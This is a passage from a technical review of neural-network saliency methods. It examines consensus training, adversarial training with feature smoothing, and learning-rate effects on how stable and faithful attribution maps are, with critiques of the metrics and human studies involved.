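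The comparison has a small flaw. The ordinary networks trained for 30 passes through the data and the consensus networks for 50, so they differed in training length as well as in the loss.

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable as long as the network still beats logistic regression, a linear model that is easy to explain. By that standard, the loss was negligible on Bank Marketing and modest on Electricity. On California Housing, consensus training removed about half of the ordinary network's advantage over logistic regression. With the Pearson correlation alone ($\mu = 0$), accuracy there fell to 80.25%, below that of logistic regression. The linear model would then be the better choice, since it is more accurate and its gradient is the same everywhere.

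### Agreeing on an uninformative answer

Two methods that always listed the features in alphabetical order would agree perfectly about any model. Training could produce a similar result with real saliency methods by making a network rely on its features very unequally. If a linear model had weights of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, ordinary differences in the feature values would rarely change the order of the contributions. The plain gradient and input times gradient would then give almost the same ranking for every district. These rankings would be right about the model but would do little to explain why it classified one district differently from another.

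A simple test for this would compare one method's scores for a district with another method's scores for a *different* district. If consensus training raised agreement across different districts as much as it raised agreement on the same district, the gain would come from a ranking that all districts share.

Schwarzschild and colleagues instead tested whether the methods still ignored useless features. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones, trained new networks, and counted how often a method's top five included at least one random feature. With a random ranking, this would happen more than 98% of the time. The table shows the percentages for ordinary training first, then for consensus training.

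| Saliency method | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Plain gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Input times gradient | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

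LIME improved from 11.8% to 9.1% on Electricity, and SmoothGrad improved from 43.1% to 0.1% on Bank Marketing. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that their loss does not corrupt the explanations. But on California Housing, where agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose so much, five of the six methods got worse, and the rate for SHAP more than doubled.

The check rules out a complete breakdown, in which the methods would rank features at random. But it can't detect a wrong order among the real features. A method that always listed the real features alphabetically, followed by the random ones, would get a perfect score.

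A random feature in the top five is also not necessarily a mistake. A network can use random features to memorise its training examples, and a faithful method should then rank them highly. If consensus training discourages memorisation, the rates fall because the network has changed, even if the methods were already accurate. The high rates for input times gradient may have another cause. If the features are centred on zero, this method gives almost no importance to a real feature whose value is close to average, so a random feature with a tiny gradient can outrank it. With only six or seven real features, this can easily put a random one in the top five.

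With so few features, it would take little compute to change each one separately and record how the output changes. This would test whether the order of the real features matches the network's behaviour.

### Linearity and weight decay

Schwarzschild and colleagues expected their loss to make networks more linear. For the function $x^2$ at $x = 2$, the slope is 4 but the average slope from 0 is 2, so the two methods used in the loss disagree. They would agree everywhere if the slope never changed. A more linear function should also bring SmoothGrad and LIME into closer agreement, because methods that sample at different distances from the input find the same slope on a linear function.

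To measure linearity, they took planes in the input space, each through three random data points, and fitted a linear function to the network's logit on each plane. On Electricity, the average absolute error of the fit fell as the weight on agreement increased.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then trained networks without the consensus loss but with increasing weight decay. The error of the linear fit fell by a similar amount, but agreement hardly improved. They conclude that linearity alone is not enough to make the methods agree.

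This result may be partly due to how the error is measured, because weight decay can lower the error by shrinking the logits. Halving all of a network's logits would halve the absolute error of the linear fit without changing how well the saliency methods agree. Dividing the error by the spread of the logits on each slice would correct for this. Weight decay did more than rescale the logits, though, because the strongest weight decay lowered accuracy on Electricity from 81.30% to 76.93%, and rescaling alone would not have changed any classifications.

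The location of the slices could matter too. The consensus loss straightens the function along the paths that integrated gradients uses. Weight decay acts on the whole network, so it may straighten the function between distant data points while leaving bends where the saliency methods evaluate it.

Linearity also can't reconcile methods that measure different things, as the housing model shows. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, identify two sources of disagreement among methods that explain a model by removing features: interactions between features, and dependencies between them in the data. Their example is

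$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

where $x_4$ tends to be high when $x_3$ is high. The first term is an interaction, since the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$. A method that considers $x_1$ alone and averages over $x_2$, which is equally often 1 and −1, gives it no importance, while a method that removes $x_1$ from the complete input finds an effect of $3x_1x_2$.

The term $2x_4$ is linear, but the methods can still disagree about it. A method that estimates the missing $x_3$ from $x_4$ attributes part of the effect of $x_3$ to $x_4$, while a method that fills in $x_3$ without using $x_4$ does not. Making a network more linear removes interactions but leaves the dependencies in the data. These dependencies help explain why linearity doesn't guarantee agreement, but not why consensus training succeeded where weight decay failed, since both used the same data. Consensus training may have succeeded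 because it made the network rely more unequally on the features. Researchers could test this by comparing how widely the scores spread in the two kinds of network.

Herbinger and colleagues reduce disagreement without retraining by splitting the data into regions where interactions or dependencies are weak. In their example, the first term becomes $3x_1$ in the region where $x_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ where $x_2 = -1$, and the methods agree about $x_1$ within each region. The model loses no accuracy because it doesn't change, and the user can see from the split that the effect of $x_1$ reverses.

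### Text classifiers

In text classifiers, a training change has raised agreement without using any saliency method in the loss. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, suspected that saliency methods disagree because a network's internal vector for each word absorbs too much of the rest of the sentence. Their most consistent remedy, called tying, keeps the vector $h_t$ for each word close to the word's original input vector $e_t$. For a text of $T$ words, the penalty is

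$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

They applied it to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and to a recurrent network with attention. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between four saliency methods, for ordinary training and then for tying.

| Task | DistilBERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective text | 0.31 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 0.88 |
| Film reviews, SST | 0.28 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.86 |
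| Question types | 0.35 → 0.53 | 0.52 → 0.93 |
| Film reviews, IMDB | 0.36 → 0.51 | 0.72 → 0.80 |

The F1 score fell by at most one point for DistilBERT and three points for the recurrent network. The gains in agreement are large, but all four methods pass gradients or scores backward through the network. LIME was too slow to include. In the ordinary recurrent network, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of 1.00, so that pair, one of six, contributed nothing to the comparison.

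Jukić and colleagues prefer the Pearson correlation to rank correlations, which penalise small differences between unimportant words. In their example, two methods give the word "great" nearly all the importance in a seven-word sentence but rank the other six words in opposite orders. The Pearson correlation is 0.99, while Kendall's rank correlation is −0.43. The methods would agree on only six of the 21 word pairs under pairwise rank agreement. Consensus training with $\mu = 0.75$ puts most of its weight on rankings, so much of the training could go toward making methods agree on the order of features that hardly matter.

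Jukić and colleagues also argue that a model can have only one correct ranking of its features, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. The housing example contradicts this, because both of its rankings are exact answers to different questions. They acknowledge that using agreement as evidence of faithfulness assumes most methods are close to the truth, which nobody can verify.

Agreement was lower for texts that DistilBERT learned easily than for ambiguous ones. With ordinary training on subjective and objective text, the correlation was 0.28 for easy texts and 0.48 for ambiguous ones. Jukić and colleagues suggest that easy texts contain many pieces of evidence that each support the answer. If so, some of the disagreement may reflect redundant evidence rather than a fault that training should correct.

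### Images

Nobody seems to have tested consensus training on image classifiers, where the results would depend heavily on what counts as a feature. For an 18-layer ResNet, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored the same large patches. The correlation was only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. A consensus loss over thousands of background pixels might mainly train the network so that the methods rank those pixels in the same order.

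Elangovan and Ting (2026) object in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that consensus training treats disagreement as a problem to solve instead of something to study. They measured how much the heat maps of three chest X-ray classifiers changed during fine-tuning, using the overlap between the highlighted areas before and after, where 1 means no change. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 (0.777 against 0.699). With Grad-CAM++, the order reversed (0.643 against 0.690). Both methods are related to Grad-CAM, so even closely related methods can produce different stability rankings. Training that made the two methods agree would hide such differences from anyone choosing between the models.

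A related approach trains a model so that one saliency method gives consistent maps across altered versions of an image. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 on brain scans so that flipping or cropping a scan would flip or crop its Grad-CAM map in the same way. The map's brightest point fell on the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%, and the share of importance inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

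The maps did not consistently improve when tested against the classifier's behaviour. The score for restoring pixels in order of importance improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the score for deleting them worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the score for removing whole regions stayed at 0.57. Akter and colleagues used one random seed and no other saliency method, and they did not measure how consistent the maps had become. The tumours may also be an incomplete guide to what the classifier should highlight, because earlier research had shown that other parts of these scans also reveal the type of tumour.

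## Adversarial training and feature smoothing

Adversarial training prepares a network for images altered slightly to make it fail. Its loss uses no heat maps or human markings, yet networks trained this way have much cleaner gradient maps. Bhusal and colleagues measured how it affects the sparsity, stability and faithfulness of those maps, and added a smoothing step to make them more stable. People who rated the maps liked the smoothed ones best. But Bhusal and colleagues tested only input-gradient methods, and an earlier comparison across method families found that localisation improved only for those methods.

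### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y; w) \Big]$$

Here $w$ is the network's weights, $\delta$ is the alteration, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the most any pixel value may change. Finding the worst alteration exactly is impractical for a deep network, so training approximates it by moving every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, cutting back any change larger than $\varepsilon$, and repeating this several times. It then updates the weights using the altered image.

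For a linear model, the worst alteration moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction counts against the correct class. In the example below, a high score favours the correct class, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, and the learning rate is 1.

| Feature (invented data) | Value | Altered value | Weight | Weight after an ordinary step | Weight after an adversarial step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
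| Strong | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.000 | 1.259 | 1.248 |
| Weak | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.429 |

The weak feature slightly supports the correct class, so ordinary training raises its weight. But a change of 0.3 makes the feature support the wrong class, so adversarial training lowers the weight.

### Sparser maps

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this for one-layer models. If a feature's average association with the label is weaker than $\varepsilon$, adversarial training tends to shrink its weight, and the weaker the association, the faster the weight shrinks. In such a model, integrated gradients gives each feature a score proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so features with weights near zero get scores near zero.

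They measured sparsity with the Gini index. With the absolute scores of $d$ pixels sorted from smallest to largest, $\phi_{(1)}, \dots, \phi_{(d)}$, it is

$$G = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\sum_j \phi_{(j)}} \cdot \frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

The Gini index is 0 for four equal scores, 0.4 for scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.75, the maximum for four scores, when only one is non-zero. With thousands of pixels, the maximum is close to 1.

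The table shows the change in the Gini index of integrated gradients, with the loss of accuracy in brackets. The last column shows ordinary training with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, a standard way to make them sparse.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.06 (0.8%) | +0.004 (0.4%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | +0.06 (4.7%) | +0.008 (3.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.081 (0.57%) | +0.022 (1.51%) |
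| Mushroom (tabular) | +0.06 (2.5%) | +0.06 (2.6%) |
| Spambase (tabular) | +0.17 (0.9%) | +0.15 (0.1%) |

The weight penalty worked almost as well for the tabular data, where the models had one layer, but much less well for the image networks. Sparse weights alone therefore don't explain the sparser image maps.

Another result in the same study makes integrated gradients less suitable as a held-out method. Chalasani and colleagues proved that, for one-layer models with common losses, the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on integrated gradients. The penalty is the total size of the integrated gradients scores for the change in *loss* between the original and the altered input. In the example above, the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.44, with 0.09 of the rise attributed to the strong feature and 0.05 to the weak one. Although the equivalence isn't exact for deep networks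 and people normally explain a logit, not the loss, a gain in integrated gradients after adversarial training is less independent of the training than it looks.

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) used adversarial training to give gradient maps a sparse, connected structure. They argue that the usual alternative, cleaning up a map after computing it, often makes the map less faithful to the original gradient.

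### Whether gradients mark the evidence in use

Sparse maps can still highlight the wrong pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with a variant of ROAR. They trained one new network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images that kept only the pixels with the smallest. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate than the second.

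For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept, meaning that the pixels with the *smallest* gradients were more useful. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive and grew with the budget $\varepsilon$.

Since retraining measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, they also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, with the digit on top in 50% of images, chosen at random. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while the adversarially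 trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the ordinary gradients no longer highlighted the pattern. They conclude that gradients "leak", meaning that the gradients for one image also mark places where the evidence appears in *other* images. They proved that, for a simplified version of the data, an ideal ordinary network can have equally large gradients in every place where the evidence might be.

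The leaking gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because a small change to the pattern would change the logit, but it is a misleading guide to what the classification of this image depends on. Adversarial training brought sensitivity and dependence closer together, which is better evidence of a real improvement than sparsity is. However, the main experiments cover only the plain gradient. A method that blanks out each half of the image in turn would have given the pattern almost no importance even in the ordinary network.

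### Why the gradients look meaningful

Gradients of adversarially trained networks often resemble the object in the picture. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain this in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* by dividing the gradient into two parts. Realistic images make up the data manifold, a tiny, thin region of all possible arrangements of pixels. One part of the gradient points along the manifold, towards other realistic images, and the other points out of it, towards something like the same picture covered in static.

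A penalty on the size of the gradient shrinks both parts. Shrinking the first part lowers accuracy, because a classifier must respond to realistic differences, such as those between a bird and a car. The second part can shrink without lowering accuracy, so training mostly removes it, and the gradient that remains looks like a realistic change to the image.

To test this, Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the directions in which an image generator would move the pixels to make the picture more realistic. The similarity rose as they strengthened the robustness training, peaked at a moderate level, and then fell. Beyond that level, the networks also stopped responding to realistic differences, and accuracy dropped steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robustness training has this effect on deep networks.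 *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) gives a different explanation, that the maps of robust networks line up better with nearby class boundaries.

The theory predicts that an ideal classifier's gradients highlight whatever part of the image carries information about the class, whether or not people would consider it good evidence. If a source tag appears mostly on horse pictures, the tag carries such information.

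### From curvature to smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues began with the question of why gradient maps change when the image barely does. They analysed a one-layer model $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function. Its gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so for two nearby images $x$ and $x'$

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup|H''| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|$$

The second derivative $H''$ is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. For integrated gradients with baseline $u$, the bound is

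$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le \Big( \sup|H'| \, \|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2} \sup|H''| \, \|w\|^2 \, \|x - u\| \Big) \|x' - x\|$$

The first term remains even without curvature, because integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, which changes with the image.

As a remedy, Bhusal and colleagues propose a filter inside the network. After the first block of layers, it replaces every value in a feature map with a weighted average of the 3-by-3 neighbourhood around it, which dampens rapid fluctuations. They also train this network adversarially. The bounds motivate the filter but don't prove that it works, since they cover a model with one layer and no filter.

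### Measuring stability and faithfulness

Bhusal and colleagues measured stability in two ways. For input stability, they added noise to an image without changing the predicted class, and computed the structural similarity of the two heat maps, a standard measure of how alike two pictures are. For output stability, they used relative output stability, or ROS, from *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022):

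$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max\big( \|z(x) - z(x')\|, \; \epsilon_{\min} \big)}$$

Here $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class, $z$ is the list of logits, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The numerator is the percentage change in each pixel's score. ROS is high if the map changes a lot while the logits hardly change, so lower is better.

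The percentages allow comparisons between saliency methods with different scales, but they penalise sparse maps. Suppose two pixels each have a score of 0.5, and both scores change by 0.05, or 10%. If the scores were 0.95 and 0.05, the same changes would be 5% and 100%, and ROS would be about seven times as high.

The denominator makes ROS hard to compare across networks. Adversarial training is meant to make the logits less sensitive to small changes in the image. If it halves that sensitivity, ROS doubles even if the maps change by the same percentages as before. Doubling all of a network's logits would also halve its ROS without changing any map's pattern. A worse ROS after adversarial training could therefore mean that the maps are less stable, that they are sparser, or that the logits are *more* stable.

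For faithfulness, they used ROAD ("remove and debias"), the deletion test with noisy filling that Rong and colleagues developed. Its rankings of saliency methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels went first and 0.94 in the reverse order. Bhusal and colleagues report the average drop in accuracy over $L$ removal steps,

$$\frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big)$$

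where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, and a larger drop is better. As with other deletion scores, a difference between two networks may partly reflect how they respond to damaged images, and the comparison has no random-removal baseline.

### Three datasets

The experiments used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell considerably. The table gives accuracy on intact images, with accuracy on attacked images in brackets.

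| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 89.9% (9.5%) | 90.9% (4.8%) | 96.3% (1.6%) |
| Adversarial | 79.9% (67.7%) | 80.5% (54.3%) | 70.8% (12.2%) |
| Adversarial and smoothed | 80.3% (66.8%) | 80.8% (53.9%) | 66.6% (13.5%) |

On ImageNette, the smoothed network made about nine times as many errors as the natural one and still misclassified most attacked images. Accuracy fell the most on this dataset, which is odd because the budget was only 1/255, compared with 0.1 on the others. Accuracy fell far less on CIFAR-10 in Chalasani and colleagues' work, probably because their budget was much smaller.

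The next table gives the scores for natural, adversarial and smoothed adversarial training, in that order.

| Saliency method and dataset | Gini index (higher is better) | ROS (lower is better) | ROAD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 → 0.74 → 0.73 | 11.03 → 13.12 → 11.77 | 0.22 → 0.21 → 0.23 |
| Plain gradient, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 → 0.67 | 2.33 → 2.55 → 2.54 | 0.20 → 0.23 → 0.24 |
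| Plain gradient, ImageNette | 0.51 → 0.53 → 0.54 | 2.74 → 2.88 → 2.77 | 0.13 → 0.13 → 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 0.77 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 7.26 → 9.19 → 8.56 | 0.32 → 0.31 → 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 → 0.71 → 0.71 | 4.25 → 4.48 → 4.36 | 0.42 → 0.49 → 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNette | 0.63 → 0.66 → 0.67 | 5.56 → 5.60 → 5.57 | 0.33 → 0.40 → 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the saliency maps sparser in every row, though only slightly on ImageNette, where it also added little robustness. It improved input stability on all three datasets, and feature smoothing improved stability further.

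Smoothing consistently improves output stability compared with adversarial training alone, as Bhusal and colleagues say, but in all six rows the smoothed network still has a worse ROS than the natural one. For the plain gradient on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised ROS by 0.22 and smoothing lowered it by only 0.01. Someone who cares mainly about output stability, and accepts ROS as a measure of it, would do better to keep the natural network.

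They also say that smoothing preserves faithfulness. For the plain gradient, the smoothed network has the best ROAD score on every dataset. For integrated gradients, smoothing lowered the score on two datasets and left it unchanged on the third, compared with adversarial training alone. On Fashion-MNIST the score fell from 0.32 with natural training to 0.28. The tables give no margins of error, so many of the smaller differences may be noise.

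### Other filters

To find out whether the Gaussian filter was special, Bhusal and colleagues replaced it with a plain average or a median of the neighbourhood. These are the ROS values:

| Saliency method and dataset | Natural | Adversarial | With mean filter | With median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 12.16 | 10.01 |
| Plain gradient, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.59 | 2.54 |
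| Plain gradient, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.52 | 2.55 |
| Integrated gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 7.26 | 9.19 | 10.18 | 11.94 |
| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.60 | 4.13 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNette | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.03 | 5.08 |

The median filter beat natural training in four of the six rows, while the Gaussian filter never beat it in the main results. But on Fashion-MNIST, the median filter gave the plain gradient its best score and integrated gradients its worst, so a filter can evidently help one method and harm another in the same family. In three rows, ROS was worse with the mean filter than with adversarial training alone.

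This comparison repeats the Gaussian results but gives 4.16 for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, where the main results give 4.36. The natural network scored 4.25, so smoothing gives better output stability than natural training under one figure and worse under the other.

All the filtered networks were also adversarially trained. Testing a naturally trained network with the same filter would show whether smoothing alone can stabilise the maps, perhaps without losing ten or more points of accuracy.

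### Beyond input gradients

Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their results extend to other kinds of explanation, such as LIME. In an earlier study, *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) partly answered this question for adversarial training, but not for smoothing. They ran nine saliency methods on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five ImageNet architectures.

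Adversarial training significantly improved localisation for the three gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. It made no significant difference for CAM and Grad-CAM, or for the four perturbation methods, which included LIME and RISE. This matches the invented model C, whose gradients improved while its other maps stayed the same.

In all three groups, adversarially trained networks did better on the deletion test, which removes the most important pixels, but worse on the test that adds those pixels to a blank image. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute both results to confidence, the probability a network assigns to its answer. Confidence averaged 0.89 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one. Across networks, average confidence correlated with the deletion score at 0.88, so they advise against using such scores to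 compare networks that differ in confidence.

The gain in localisation may not justify retraining either. Grad-CAM localised 62% of objects correctly and the plain gradient 47%, averaged over the ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Someone who only wants to locate the object could use Grad-CAM on the network they already have. If they need a robust network anyway, training on a mixture of original and altered images is a better compromise. It gave a ResNet-50 77.3% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training and 56.3% for training on altered images alone, and its localisation scores fell between those of the other two training methods.

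### Liking a map and predicting the network

Bhusal and colleagues also showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision plain-gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students didn't know which network had produced which map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

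| | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the smoothed maps, and their comments explain why. They called the natural maps too noisy and the adversarial ones sharper but incomplete, and praised the smoothed maps for matching the object. These are judgements of plausibility. The students never saw how a map changed when the image did, so they couldn't judge its stability, and they didn't have to predict what the network would do. Their trust was more than a point higher for the smoothed networks than for the natural ones, although the smoothed networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets.

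*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) directly tested how well people understood a network, in an experiment with 1,150 participants. In each of three sessions, people studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. A map's utility is the accuracy of these predictions divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no maps, combined over the sessions. A utility of 1 means the map gave no benefit.

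One network used the image background to distinguish huskies from wolves, another classified leaves that laypeople can't tell apart, and the third often confused two species of fox. For the husky-wolf and fox networks, half the examples were ones the network got wrong, so people couldn't succeed just by naming the animal.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
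| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the biased network, where people needed to notice the background. No map helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of the image the network uses but not what it detects there, which helps little when both species have similar ears and snouts. Deletion scores didn't predict which maps would be useful, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. A better ROAD score for the smoothed maps therefore doesn't guarantee that people would understand the network better.

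More recent studies still test whether people can predict a model's output. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird classifiers, counts a participant's prediction as correct if it matches the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predict how an AI will classify time series from heat maps that overlap the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They also give ratings, so the study can compare what people like with what they can predict.

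*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a harder version, in which people see an image and its explanation and then predict the network's answer for an altered image. This would suit adversarial training, which aims to change how the network responds to alterations. Separate groups could see maps from the natural, adversarial and smoothed networks. Each network would also need a group that saw no maps, because a network that makes more mistakes may be harder to predict regardless of its maps.

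## Raising the learning rate: gradient maps against attention maps

The learning rate sets the size of each update to a network's weights during training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found that raising it made networks more accurate and their gradient maps steadier, without an extra loss term. But in ordinary transformers, most attention maps became less steady. The study compared seven training regimes using six gradient-based saliency methods and five attention-based ones.

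### Measuring how far a map turns

The study measures stability by searching for the small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that alters its heat map $e(x)$ the most:

$$R = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left\| \frac{e(x)}{\|e(x)\|} - \frac{e(x+\delta)}{\|e(x+\delta)\|} \right\| - \gamma \, \| l(x) - l(x+\delta) \|$$

Dividing each map by its length removes its overall brightness and leaves only the pattern. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the two maps, the first term equals $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, which is 0 for identical patterns, 1.41 for maps at right angles and 2 for exact opposites. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

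The second term penalises changes in the log-probabilities $l$, so the search favours changes that alter the map but not the output. But the penalty is very weak, since with $\gamma = 0.0001$ a change of 10 in the log-probabilities lowers the score by only 0.001. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore come from images whose classification changed, where the map should change too.

The maps explain log-probabilities instead of logits. For the plain gradient, this gives the same pattern as the weighted contrastive maps described earlier, so a vector shared by all the classes can't affect the result.

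The search took 10 steps of 0.01 for gradient-based methods and 50 steps of 0.05 for attention-based ones, so the scores of the two groups aren't directly comparable.

### Why large steps need flat minima

The argument for a high learning rate starts with the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. Suppose a network has one weight $w$ and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}aw^2$, with curvature $a$ and a minimum at zero. A step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta a$. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of 20. At a learning rate of 0.09, the multiplier is −0.8, so $w$ changes sign at every step but approaches zero. At 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, so $w$ moves further from zero at every step. Training can settle in this minimum only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$.

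Cohen and colleagues found that when real networks are trained on the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then stays there. They call this the edge of stability. When they lowered the learning rate partway through training, the curvature started to rise again.

Networks usually train on small batches instead, which adds noise. Wu and Su (2023) proved a stricter limit for this case in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. At a stable minimum, the curvatures in all directions can't add up to more than $2/\eta$. Their proof assumes squared error, one example per batch and a network that fits its training data perfectly. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, as Mehrpanah and colleagues did for a ResNet-50, would lower this limit from 400 to 4.

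All this concerns the weights, but heat maps depend on how the output responds to the *image*. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, connect the two through the first layer, which multiplies weights by pixel values. With one weight and one pixel, the output is $f = g(wx)$, and

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = w\,g'(wx) = \frac{w}{x} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}$$

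If the output barely responds to changes in a weight, it also barely responds to changes in the pixel it multiplies, unless the weight is large compared with the pixel value. In experiments with clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, the weight and pixel gradients rose and fell together, and high learning rates made both smaller.

Proposition 1 of Mehrpanah and colleagues combines these results. It states that, of two networks that differ in learning rate, the one with the higher rate should on average have no more curvature with respect to the image. The proposition assumes that:

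- training is close to convergence, with a constant learning rate;
- the loss is smooth in both the weights and the image;
- a certain ratio of signal strength to sensitivity, added up over the layers, does not fall as the learning rate rises.

They checked the last assumption on a three-layer network for handwritten digits. The experiments themselves used a learning rate that decreased slowly during training.

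The proposition describes an average trend and relies on upper limits on curvature, which a network can fall below. It also concerns the size of changes in the gradient, while the sensitivity score measures the angle between maps. Halving a network's gradients everywhere would halve the changes but leave the angles the same. So the proposition gives a reason to expect steadier maps, but most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

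### Seven training regimes

The main experiments used ImageNette and networks trained from scratch. Two regimes replaced the ReLU units with smoother ones, either before or after training. Another penalised large input gradients. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights shift slightly. The table shows accuracy and the sensitivity of the plain gradient.

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity |
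|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
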